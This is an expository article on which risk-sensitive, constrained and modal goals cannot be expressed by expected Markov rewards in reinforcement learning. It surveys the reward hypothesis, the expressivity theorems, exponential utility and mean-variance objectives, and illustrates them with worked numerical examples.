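# Risk-sensitive and modal goals that expected Markov rewards cannot express

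## What a Markov reward can say, and what it means to express a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. A designer sets the agent's goal with a reward, a number the agent receives after each step. The agent learns to maximize the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones scaled down. In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, not on anything that happened earlier. This is called a Markov reward, after the mathematician Andrey Markov, who studied processes whose future depends only on the present state.

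Many goals fit this form easily. For example, a chess program can receive 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. Other goals fit badly. An investor may want a high total but care a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes. This goal is risk-sensitive because it depends on how the total spreads around its average. The owner of a cleaning robot may want the way back to the charger to stay open, whether or not the robot ever goes back. This goal is modal, a word philosophers use for facts about what is possible as opposed to what happens. Whether a Markov reward can express such goals is a mathematical question. Most of the known answers are negative, but they depend heavily on what "expressing a goal" means.

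### Markov decision processes

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define it by six ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function τ that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action, a probability distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for picking actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state and follows the same rule at every time step, though the rule may involve a coin toss. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the return of that trajectory is the discounted sum

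G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Returns depend on chance in both the environment and the policy, so each policy produces a probability distribution of returns. The standard objective, J(π), uses only the mean of policy π's distribution. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy order.

A courier robot at a depot can wait or deliver, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leaves the robot where it is. Delivering gives a reward of 10 and moves it to a finished state, where every later reward is 0. Waiting twice and then delivering gives a return of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. If the policy delivers with probability p at each step, its expected return J satisfies J = 10p + 0.9(1 − p)J, because waiting leaves the robot in the same state one step later. Solving for J gives J = 10p / (0.1 + 0.9p), which is 0 when p = 0, about 9.09 when p = 0.5, and 10 when p = 1.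 J increases with p, so expected return ranks these policies by p.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if the hypothesis is true, and if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as John McCarthy held, then solving reinforcement learning is enough for building artificial intelligence.

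In their workshop abstract *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate reject the hypothesis, arguing that no Markov reward can express several natural classes of task. Bowling and colleagues list the conditions under which the hypothesis holds, without accepting or rejecting it outright. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because the hypothesis can fail when any of those conditions is not met. Researchers disagree more about what "goal" means.

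### Four things a task might be

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses a thought experiment to separate two questions. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent that maximises reward. The first question is what Alice's task is, and the second is which reward would convey it to Bob. An answer to the second makes sense only after someone has answered the first.

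Suppose that a task is a single desired policy. If that policy is stationary and deterministic, some reward always makes it optimal. For example, the agent can receive 0 when it takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. The desired policy then collects a total of 0, which is the maximum. It is also the only optimal policy if we compare policies from every state. If we compare them from a fixed start state, ties can appear. Abel and colleagues give an environment with two states in which the agent never reaches the second. Two policies that differ only in what they would do there collect identical rewards, so no reward can rank one above the other. Apart from such ties, the reward hypothesis is true when a task is a single policy of this kind, but the designer must already know the right action in every state to construct the reward this way.

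When several policies are acceptable, a reward must make exactly those policies optimal. In a grid world, where an agent moves up, down, left or right between squares, four policies satisfy the task "always go in the same direction". If always-left and always-up are both optimal from every square, then "left" and "up" are both optimal actions in every square. A policy that goes left in one square and up in the next is therefore also optimal, even though it breaks the instruction. Skalse and Abate show more generally that a set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if one can list the permitted actions for each state so that the set contains exactly the policies that keep to those lists. No such lists exist for "always go in the same direction", because the actions permitted in one square depend on what the agent does in the others.

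The same criterion excludes "play rock, paper and scissors equally often". If the even mixture is optimal, each of the three actions must be optimal by itself, so always playing rock is also optimal. The opponent in a Markov decision process is a fixed part of the environment and does not adapt, so the agent never gains by randomising. The even mixture is the right way to play against a clever opponent because that opponent can adapt.

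Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker sense of expressing a task, in which every acceptable policy must have a higher expected return than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not be equally good. Some tasks can be expressed only in this weaker sense. Suppose there are two states and two actions, and the only unacceptable policy is to take the second action in both states. No reward can make the other three policies equally optimal without making the unacceptable one optimal too, but a reward that is lower for the second action in each state ranks the unacceptable policy last. The task "use a different action in each of the two states" can't be expressed even in the weaker sense if the agent visits both states on the same schedule whatever it does. Each policy's expected return is then one term for the first state plus one for the second, so the returns of the two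 acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, and the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

A richer way to define a task is as a ranking of trajectories. For example, an agent orders a main course and then a wine, but the state at the second step does not record the course. The diner prefers white wine with fish and red with meat. A Markov reward assigns one number to white wine and one to red, so it cannot match both preferences. Recording the course in the state solves the problem, and Bowling and colleagues note that a similar construction of states fixes the two-action example.

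The last candidate is a ranking of policies. Abel and colleagues motivate it with a small grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" picks out the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that stands still. They prove that for each of the three richer notions (acceptable sets, rankings of policies, rankings of trajectories) there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the result for acceptable sets as if it held in every finite environment. This is too strong, because an environment with only one action in each state has only one policy, so any reward works.

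### Why rank every policy?

Skalse and Abate say that a reward expresses a goal if its expected return ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. They use the whole ranking because training in a complex environment, such as robotics, almost never finds the best policy. It produces an imperfect policy, and which one depends on how the reward ranks imperfect policies. A reward that ranks the best policy first but misorders the others could therefore steer training towards the wrong one. Abel and Ho develop an interpretation of this definition in which the reward function is like a sentence and the ranking is its meaning. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged, so it is like rewording a sentence without changing what it means.

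The weakness of this definition is its strictness. The reward must rank every pair of policies as the goal does, including pairs that no training method would ever produce, so a reward that misranks only hopeless policies still fails. Skalse and Abate's negative results are therefore best read as ruling out an exact match. They don't prove that training on a well-chosen reward would go badly, and Skalse and Abate leave for further work the question of how much one can lose by approximating such a goal with a Markov reward.

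### Linearity, and the one-choice test

Why Markov rewards have these limits becomes clearer from another way of computing J. For each state s and action a, add up the probabilities that the agent is in s and takes a at time 0, 1, 2 and so on, and discount each by the matching power of γ:

m(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the discounted visit frequency of the pair. The frequencies depend on the policy and the environment, and not on the reward. The expected return is then

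J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · m(s, a),

with the sum over all pairs. For the courier that tosses a fair coin, the pair "depot, deliver" has frequency 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.909, and ten times that is the 9.09 found above. Skalse and Abate build their proofs on this decomposition. Once the environment is fixed, all that a designer can do by choosing R is to choose the weights in a linear function. If two policies with memory share the same visit frequencies, they get the same expected return from every Markov reward, even if one of them has returns that scatter far more widely.

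Linearity also lets a computer check whether a Markov reward can express a given task. Abel and colleagues treat the rewards as unknowns and write one linear condition for each comparison the task demands. For a set of acceptable policies, it is enough to compare them with the policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action. A standard linear program then finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They tested random sets of policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, using 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks are therefore not limited to contrived examples, at least in toy environments with randomly drawn tasks, though human goals are not drawn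 at random.

For a particular goal there is often a quicker route, which needs only one decision. Let the agent face a choice between actions a and b exactly once, and let everything after the choice be fixed. Write J_a and J_b for the expected returns that follow the two actions. A policy that picks b with probability p has

J(p) = (1 − p)J_a + pJ_b = J_a + p(J_b − J_a).

This is a straight line in p, so more b is always better if J_b is larger, always worse if J_a is larger, and makes no difference if they are equal. No Markov reward can therefore express a goal that ranks some mixture of a and b strictly above both pure choices, or strictly below both. The same holds for a goal that treats two values of p as equally good and a third as better or worse.

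For example, a courier can take a fast route, which always breaks one parcel, or a slow route, which breaks none. The owner wants speed, provided that the expected number of broken parcels is at most 0.3. The best policy takes the fast route with probability 0.3. It beats both always taking the slow route and always taking the fast route, which violates the limit. As the probability of taking the fast route increases, the policy's ranking rises until 0.3 and then drops, so the goal fails the test.

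The test depends only on how a goal orders policies. A goal that scores them by p² passes, because p² gives the same order as p. Passing proves little, since a goal may pass for one choice and fail for combinations of several. The test also applies when a single state's choice recurs, provided the rest of the policy stays fixed. J is then always a ratio of two linear functions of p with a positive denominator, so it cannot switch between rising and falling as p increases. For example, the courier at the depot faces the same choice again after every wait, and its expected return, 10p / (0.1 + 0.9p), is curved but rises throughout.

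### The five axioms

Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a designer's preferences between lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories, or sequences of observations and actions. One policy is better than another if the designer prefers the first policy's lottery at every history length beyond some point. They ask which preferences correspond to a Markov reward.

Four of their axioms come from the expected utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern founded in the 1940s. Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, either one is preferred or both are equally good. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

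Of the axioms, independence matters most for risk. It requires someone who prefers an apple to a banana to also prefer a coin that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that yields a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, provided both coins have the same probability of heads. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, defend the axiom by imagining that the coin has already landed, unseen. If it shows tails, both coins yield chocolate, and if it shows heads, the apple is better, so there is no reason to choose the coin with the banana.

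Preferences that satisfy these four axioms have a utility function u that assigns each history a number, so that one lottery is better than another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The reward hypothesis then holds in a trivial form, because if we define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far, the rewards add up to u. But this reward depends on the entire past, and the difficulty is finding one that is Markov.

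The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes the gap. Put the same step t in front of two possible continuations A and B. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step t alone. An earlier step may shrink the difference between two futures. It may not reverse the difference, or shrink it for some futures and not for others. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the case γ = 1 with a fair coin that decides which of two histories will happen, when one of the two must have an extra step at its front. The designer must not care which one gets the delay, even if one history is far better than the other. The diner breaks the axiom at once: starting with fish makes white wine the better continuation and starting with meat makes it the worse one, and no non-negative factor can do both.

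They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every step t and history h. The discount may vary from step to step, so the result covers more cases than the usual set-up with one fixed γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved a similar result a year earlier. They assumed only that the past never changes the ranking of futures, and obtained a reward and a positive multiplier for each step, where the multiplier may exceed 1.

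Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether it ought to. They challenge completeness by citing the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of values such as happiness and justice, which may have no common measure. They challenge independence by citing the economist Maurice Allais's paradox. Many people violate independence by preferring a sure million to a gamble that offers a good chance of more and a tiny chance of nothing, then switching to the riskier option once the two choices share a large chance of nothing.

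Bowling and colleagues reply to the evidence on human irrationality by distinguishing how people behave from what goals they would state. This is a fair reply for slips and biases, but it does not address someone who thinks the Allais choices over and stands by them.

### Three ways to fall outside

A goal can satisfy the first four axioms and still lack a Markov reward because its utility does not add up over time. Suppose that a customer needs two parcels, each worth the same, and has no use for a third. Each complete history has a clear value, and gambles between histories rank by expected value, as von Neumann and Morgenstern require. The fifth axiom fails, however, because after one delivery the first further parcel still adds as much value as before, while the second adds none, and no single factor γ(t) can account for both. A Markov reward could express the goal only if the state included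 the number of deliveries so far. Risk aversion over the total return often takes this form, with further units of return worth less once the total is high. Skalse and Abate prove that, when γ is at least 0.5, the only changes to the return that preserve its ranking of all conceivable trajectories are shifting and rescaling.

Other goals depend on how likely different histories are, as well as on what happens in each one. For the owner who limits expected breakages, no utility over single histories gives the right ranking when averaged, because whether a fast trip is acceptable depends on how likely the other fast trips are. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals violate independence. For example, one lottery wins because its rival breaks the limit, but when both are mixed with the same harmless alternative, both respect the limit and the rival wins. Recording the past in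 the state would not fix this by itself, because the missing information is what might have happened and how often.

Finally, a goal may depend on something that is not in the histories. Suppose a robot makes the same movements and sees the same things in two warehouses, but the door behind it could have been reopened in only one of them. The histories are identical, but an owner who wants the way back to stay open judges them differently. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to the environment, so their definition excludes this goal before their axioms apply. Skalse and Abate show that an ordinary reward can reproduce the owner's ranking in any one known environment, but that no single reward can do so in every environment unless the ranking's dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues found a related obstacle for tasks that don't depend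 on what is possible. Such a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

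## Concave utility of the total return

Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble that pays 11 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5, so an agent that maximises expected return takes it. Skalse and Abate use this example because a designer might well prefer the certain 5. Economists usually describe such a preference with a concave utility function f, under which each further unit of return adds less utility than the one before. The goal is then to maximise the expected value of f(G), where G is the return.

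The square root is one such function. If the agent has gathered nothing so far, it prefers the certain reward, which has a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of ½√11 ≈ 1.66. If it has already gathered 100, it prefers the gamble, because the expected utility is ½(√100 + √111) ≈ 10.27 with the gamble and √105 ≈ 10.25 with the certain reward. The preference switches when the agent has gathered 10.125. All amounts are discounted to the starting time.

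The change also appears in the certainty equivalent, which *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) defines as the sure amount that has the same utility as a random one. Under square-root utility, the gamble's certainty equivalent is 2.75 for an agent with nothing and 5.43 for an agent with 100.

The right action therefore depends on the past. Suppose that the agent arrives at the choice with either 0 or 100, each with probability one half, and that the state does not record which. Always playing safe has an expected utility of 6.24, always gambling has 5.96, and tossing a coin gives something in between. Playing safe after 0 and gambling after 100 gives 6.25, more than any stationary policy can achieve. Skalse and Abate point out that for every Markov reward, some stationary policy maximises the expected return. No Markov reward can therefore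 rank the policy with memory strictly above every stationary policy.

Applying the utility f to each reward separately gives another Markov reward, f(R(s, a)), but it can miss risk in the total return. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (Osogami, 2012) gives an example with two payment plans. The first costs $1,000 today. The second costs $1,000 a day for 20 days with probability 0.0475, and otherwise nothing. The second plan has a lower mean cost, $950, but a nearly 5% chance of costing $20,000, so a cautious person could reasonably choose the first. Let u be the disutility of paying $1,000 on one day. Summed over the days, the expected disutility is u for the first plan and at most 20 × 0.0475 × u = 0.95u for the second. The second plan looks better whatever the shape of the utility function, because no single day costs more than $1,000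 and the sum ignores the fact that the bad days come together.

### Why the utility does not add up

The obstacle also appears in a smaller calculation that involves no chance at all. At time 0 and again at time 1, an agent can collect a parcel for a reward of 1 or skip it for a reward of 0. After that it always skips. The four possible returns are 0, 1, γ and 1 + γ. Take the quadratic utility f(G) = G − αG², with α positive and small enough that f is still rising at 1 + γ. What the second parcel adds after a first one, minus what it adds without a first one, is

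f(1 + γ) − f(1) − f(γ) + f(0) = −2αγ.

Under a concave utility, the second parcel is worth less to an agent that already has one. Any Markov reward has one number for collecting and one for skipping, so collecting the second parcel instead of skipping it changes the return by the same amount whether or not the agent already has one.

The argument holds for any strictly concave f, not just the quadratic. A given gain raises f less when the total is already higher, so the difference is negative for every discount factor between 0 and 1.

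### Theorem 2 and its proof

Skalse and Abate's Theorem 2, mentioned earlier, is more general and also covers utilities that are concave in one range and convex in another. It compares two Markov rewards, R₁ and R₂, with the same states, actions and discount factor γ ≥ 0.5. If their returns, G₁ and G₂, rank every pair of trajectories the same way, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some a and some positive b. An increasing utility function f never changes the ranking of trajectories. So if f(G₁) is the return of some Markov reward, f can only shift and rescale G₁, and an agent with that utility is not averse to risk.

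The proof, in Skalse and Abate's supplementary material, represents each trajectory as a point. Its coordinates are the discounted visit counts of the state-action pairs, where a visit at time t adds γᵗ to a pair's count. The return is a linear function of these counts, as it is of the visit frequencies of policies. The counts are never negative, and they always sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With three pairs, the points that meet these two conditions form a triangle. With more pairs, they form a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. A trajectory that repeats one pair forever is at a corner.

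Every point on the triangle's edges corresponds to a trajectory, though some points inside it may not. An edge joins the corners of two pairs, x and y, and its points differ in how much of the total weight falls on x. To give x weight w, a trajectory must visit x at times t whose weights γ^t sum to w. Skalse and Abate find these times by writing w in base 1/γ. When γ is at least 0.5, the base is at most 2, so every digit is 0 or 1. The trajectory visits x at the times where the digit is 1 and y at the rest. With γ = 0.5 and w = 1.25, for example, it visits x at times 0 and 2, because 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

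The usual expansion of a large w can start with a power greater than 1, which no time step provides. Going through the times in order and visiting x whenever the step's weight still fits in what remains of w avoids this problem. The powers after γᵗ sum to γᵗ⁺¹/(1 − γ), which is at least γᵗ exactly when γ ≥ 0.5, so under that condition later steps can always make up for one that was too big. With γ = 0.4, the steps after time 0 sum to only 0.67, so no trajectory gives x a weight between 0.67 and 1.

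The points where G₁ has the same value as at the centre of the triangle form a line, unless G₁ is the same everywhere, in which case the theorem is trivial. This line meets the boundary of the triangle at two points, and both correspond to trajectories. Since these trajectories have equal G₁, by assumption they also have equal G₂. G₂ is linear, so it is constant along the line too. Two linear functions that are constant along the same line differ only by shifting and rescaling, and the shared ranking makes the scaling factor positive. In higher dimensions, a flat surface replaces the line and meets the edges at enough points to determine the surface.

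Skalse and Abate say it is unclear whether the theorem needs γ ≥ 0.5, and add that practitioners almost always use a larger value, typically at least 0.9. The theorem does fail for small enough γ. Suppose that γ = 0.2 and a single state has three actions, which earn 0, 1 and 2 under one reward and 0, 1 and 3 under another. Later steps are discounted so heavily that the first step where two trajectories differ always decides which has the higher return. Both rewards therefore rank all trajectories identically, although neither is a shifted and rescaled copy of the other.

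Four corollaries apply the theorem to the standard risk-averse utilities: exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic. If a Markov reward does not treat all policies alike, no second Markov reward has a return equal to any of these utilities applied to the first reward's return. The table also gives each function's Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −f″/f′, which measures the agent's risk aversion at a given level of return.

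| Utility | f(G), with α > 0 | Returns allowed | Arrow–Pratt coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 − e^(−αG) | any | α |
| Power | (G^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α), α ≠ 1 | positive | α/G |
| Logarithmic | ln G | positive | 1/G |
| Quadratic | G − αG² | below 1/(2α) | 2α/(1 − 2αG) |

Skalse and Abate print the exponential utility as 1 − e^(αc), which falls as c rises, so the table restores the missing minus sign in the exponent. Their corollary allows exponents of either sign, so the slip does not affect it. The corollaries also assume γ ≥ 0.5, but this is unnecessary because all four functions are strictly concave and the parcel calculation rules them out for every γ.

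The square root is a power utility with α = 0.5, apart from a shift and a rescaling. Its risk-aversion coefficient falls as the return grows, which is why the agent with 100 accepts the gamble. Under quadratic utility, by contrast, an agent becomes more cautious the more it has, which is rather odd.

### From trajectories to policies

Theorem 2 is about trajectories, but a reward expresses a goal if it ranks policies correctly. A Markov reward might conceivably rank policies by expected utility even if its return doesn't equal the utility on every trajectory.

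For policies with memory, a short argument rules this out. Suppose a reward R₂ ranks all policies by the expected value of f(G₁). An agent can toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. The mixture's expected return under R₂ and its expected utility are each the average of the two policies' values. Two scores that average in this way and rank all policies identically differ only by a shift and a rescaling. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, every possible trajectory has a policy that follows it with certainty, so G₂ must equal f(G₁) on every possible trajectory, up to a shift and a rescaling. If the environment has only one state, every sequence of actions is possible, and Theorem 2 applies in full.

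Skalse and Abate's definition ranks only stationary policies, and for these, whether a Markov reward can express the goal depends on the environment. In a one-state environment where the agent can collect or skip forever, a reward of 1 for collecting works, because collecting more often raises the return and any increasing utility ranks the policies in the same order. A choice that the agent faces only once, with everything else fixed, is not an obstacle either. Expected utility is then linear in the probability of choosing one action, so it passes the one-choice test.

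Trouble starts with two choices whose rewards interact. Let the agent pass through two states in turn, collecting in the first with probability p and in the second with probability q, and then stop. With γ = 0.9 and f(G) = G − 0.1G², the expected utility is

0.9p + 0.819q − 0.18pq.

The policy with p = 0.91 and q = 0 and the policy with p = 0 and q = 1 both score 0.819. The policy halfway between them, with p = 0.455 and q = 0.5, scores only 0.778 because it sometimes collects both parcels and sometimes neither. The expected return of a Markov reward has no pq term in this environment, so if the first two policies have the same expected return, the halfway policy must have it too. Therefore, no Markov reward can express this goal, even among stationary policies.

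The result changes if the second state is split in two, according to whether the agent has collected the first parcel. A Markov reward can then give 0.9 for the first parcel and, for the second, 0.71 if the agent has the first and 0.91 if it doesn't. The discounted sum of these rewards equals f(G) on every path. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this exception for any environment shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state and all rewards stop at the end of a branch. Each state then identifies the whole path that led to it, so a Markov reward can make the new return equal any function of the original return.

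This is why they state Theorem 2 for all conceivable trajectories, meaning every infinite sequence of state-action pairs, including those that are impossible in a given environment. They argue that the designer would need a detailed understanding of the environment to construct the special reward, which defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning. They also argue that the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in a different environment.

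The second argument is the stronger one. A designer doesn't need a map of the tree to compute these rewards, because a program can track the return so far and give each increase in utility as a reward when it happens. However, the resulting reward is Markov only if the state determines the return so far. In the two-state version above, the program would give different rewards for the same action in the same state. The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about rewards that a designer writes once and uses in many environments. In a single known environment, whether the utility can be expressed depends on how much of the past the states record.

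### Exponential utility

One concave utility does not depend on past gains, provided that there is no discounting. Suppose that the agent has gathered w and will gather a further random amount X. Under exponential utility it wants the expected value of e^(−α(w + X)) to be as small as possible, and

e^(−α(w + X)) = e^(−αw) · e^(−αX).

The factor e^(−αw) is the same for every option, so it never changes which one is best. With α = 0.1, the gamble between 11 and nothing has a certainty equivalent of 4.06, so the agent takes the sure 5 whether it has gathered nothing or 100. The agent switches to the gamble only if α is below about 0.033.

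The parameter α sets how much the spread of outcomes matters. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that for small α the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean minus α/2 times the variance. The gamble has mean 5.5 and variance 30.25, so this approximation also puts the switch at about α = 0.033.

Because past gains drop out, the agent can find the best policy by working backwards. Let W(s) be the smallest achievable expected value of e^(−α × future reward) from state s, with W = 1 where the task ends. Then

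W(s) = minₐ e^(−αR(s, a)) · Σ τ(s′ | s, a) W(s′),

where the sum runs over possible next states s′. This is the counterpart of the Bellman equation, the standard recursion for expected return, but each reward enters as a factor instead of a term in a sum. (If the task has a fixed number of steps, W also depends on how many are left.) Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced the approach in 1972. The resulting policy is also optimal for every later part of the task, which *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) calls the principle of optimality.

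Exponential utility also comes close to having a Markov reward. If the next reward is r and the rest of the task yields G′, then

1 − e^(−α(r + G′)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) · (1 − e^(−αG′)).

This has the form that Bowling and colleagues derive from their five axioms, with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr). The exponential utility of an undiscounted total therefore satisfies all five axioms when rewards are never negative. The corollary against exponential utility still holds because it requires a fixed discount factor, whereas here the discount depends on the reward just earned. A negative reward would make the discount exceed 1, which only Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version of the result permits.

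Exponential utility may not describe anyone's real attitude to risk. With α = 0.1, an agent prefers a sure 7 to a coin toss between nothing and any prize, however large, because the certainty equivalent of the toss never exceeds 6.93. It keeps this preference even after accumulating a reward of a million. A smaller α raises this limit on the certainty equivalent but does not remove it. Giving up discounting also causes a problem, because the sum of undiscounted rewards may be infinite in a task that never ends.

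### What dynamic programming can optimise

Working backwards in this way is called dynamic programming. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) identifies exactly which goals it can optimise when the number of steps is fixed and there is no discounting. The paper's algorithm starts at the last step and picks the action whose distribution of future returns has the best score. It stores that distribution, moves one step back and repeats. Since it keeps the entire distribution, it lacks no information about the future, and it can fail only because it settles later choices regardless of what came before them or what might have happened elsewhere.

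Marthe and colleagues prove that a score must have two properties for this algorithm to find the best policy in every environment. The first is essentially the independence axiom. The second is that if one distribution scores higher than another, adding the same constant to every outcome in both distributions must not reverse their order.

For each property, they show that a score without it makes the algorithm choose wrongly in some small environment. The environment for translation is a fixed reward followed by a choice, and the choice between 5 and a gamble on 11 is an example. Under square-root utility, an algorithm that works backward from the end picks the certain 5, which is a mistake if the agent always earns 100 before it reaches the choice.

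Together the two properties leave very few options. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous score that satisfies independence ranks distributions by the expected value of some utility f. Now consider a coin toss between 0 and a small amount h, and let φ(h) be its certainty equivalent. Translation requires the same certainty equivalent at every starting level x:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

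Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives

¼f″(x) = φ″(0) · f′(x).

The ratio f″/f′ is therefore the same at every x, so the Arrow–Pratt coefficient is constant. Only straight lines and exponentials have this property. Expected return and exponential utility are thus, up to a relabelling that preserves the order of distributions, the only continuous goals that dynamic programming can optimise in every such environment. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) reports a parallel uniqueness result for risk measures that stay consistent over time.

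Distributional reinforcement learning learns the whole distribution of returns rather than just its mean. Marthe and colleagues show that this does not expand the set of goals that dynamic programming can optimise exactly, although researchers had hoped it would. They accept that it helps in other ways, such as making training more stable. Their result requires an algorithm to succeed in every environment, so an algorithm may still find the best policy for another goal in a particular environment. The result also assumes that nothing is added to the state. When the running total of rewards is added, the method in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) can optimise any expected utility over a finite number of undiscounted steps.

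A goal can be possible to optimise even if no Markov reward expresses it. For example, dynamic programming can optimise exponential utility without any change to the state, but no Markov reward with a fixed discount factor has that utility as its return.

### Discounting brings in the clock

With discounting, a future amount X that starts at time t adds only γᵗX to the return. Past gains still drop out under exponential utility, but the agent compares options by the expected value of e^(−αγᵗX). It behaves as though its risk aversion were αγᵗ, which shrinks towards zero over time. Suppose α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, and the agent chooses between a sure 5 and the gamble on 11 at every step. It should take the sure 5 up to time 10 and the gamble from time 11 onwards, when αγᵗ first drops below 0.033. The agent therefore needs to know the time, but not how much it has gathered.

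Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz present an older example by Stratton Jaquette, with γ = 0.5 and α = 1. Every second step, the agent chooses between two gambles. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1. At the first choice, the certainty equivalent is 0.68 for the first gamble and 1.10 for the second, so the second is better. By the next choice, the effective risk aversion has dropped to 0.25, and the certainty equivalents are 1.52 and 1.26. The first gamble is better from then on, so no stationary policy chooses the better gamble every time.

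Preferences can also reverse when the decision maker reconsiders later. Osogami compares a $1,000 payment due in one year with probability 0.3 and a $2,000 payment due in two years with probability 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.92 per year and a risk aversion of 0.001 per dollar, the risk-adjusted costs today are about $373 and $367, so the later payment is preferable. Just before the first year is up, with nothing new learned, the costs are about $415 and $425, so the earlier payment is preferable. The preference reverses because the decision maker restarts the discounting from the new date. Someone who kept discounting back to the original date would stick with the first decision, but would have to remember when the plan began.

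One way to avoid the clock is to change the goal. The agent can apply the risk adjustment to the value of the next state at every step, and then discount, instead of applying the utility once to the whole return. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) studies a recursive goal of this kind. Risk aversion then doesn't weaken over time, and a stationary policy is optimal. In Jaquette's example, the agent chooses the second gamble every time. However, the recursive score is no longer the expected utility of the discounted return, so a designer who cares about the spread of that return would be using a different goal.

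Algorithms for the original goal are still at an early stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) describes research on the discounted case as relatively limited, and its authors know of no earlier algorithm that learns the best stationary policy in small, fully listed state spaces. *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a recursion that leaves out the clock and is easier to solve. In some environments, this recursion ranks stationary policies differently from the discounted exponential utility it replaces.

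## Variance and mean-variance

With exponential utility and a small α, the certainty equivalent is roughly the mean return minus a multiple of the variance. Many researchers skip the utility function and penalise the variance directly. Their usual objective, called mean-variance, is

E[G] − λ Var(G),

where λ ≥ 0 sets how much the agent dislikes spread. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, trace the idea to Harry Markowitz's work of 1952 on investment portfolios, and list later uses in power systems, queues and inventories.

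Penalising variance fails for a different reason than concave utility does, because no fixed function f of the return G has the variance as its average. A certain return has zero variance, so f(G) would have to be 0 for every G, and then every gamble would have zero variance too. The same problem arises if the average of f only has to rank gambles in the same order as variance. All certain returns tie in that ranking, so f would have to be constant, and then all gambles would tie.

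Expected Markov rewards cannot express variance aversion because a return's contribution to the variance depends on which other returns were possible. A return of 2 adds nothing to the variance if it was certain, but adds to it if 0 was equally likely. Variance aversion therefore violates the independence axiom, which expected utility always satisfies.

### One decision in full

Suppose an agent chooses once between action a, which returns 0, and action b, which returns 2. The task then ends. If the agent picks b with probability p, the mean return is 2p and the mean squared return is 4p, so

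Var(G) = 4p − (2p)² = 4p(1 − p).

The variance is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and peaks at 1 when p = 0.5. An agent that cares only about low variance ranks the two pure choices equally and the fair coin last. By the one-choice test, no Markov reward can produce this ranking, because its expected return is linear in p.

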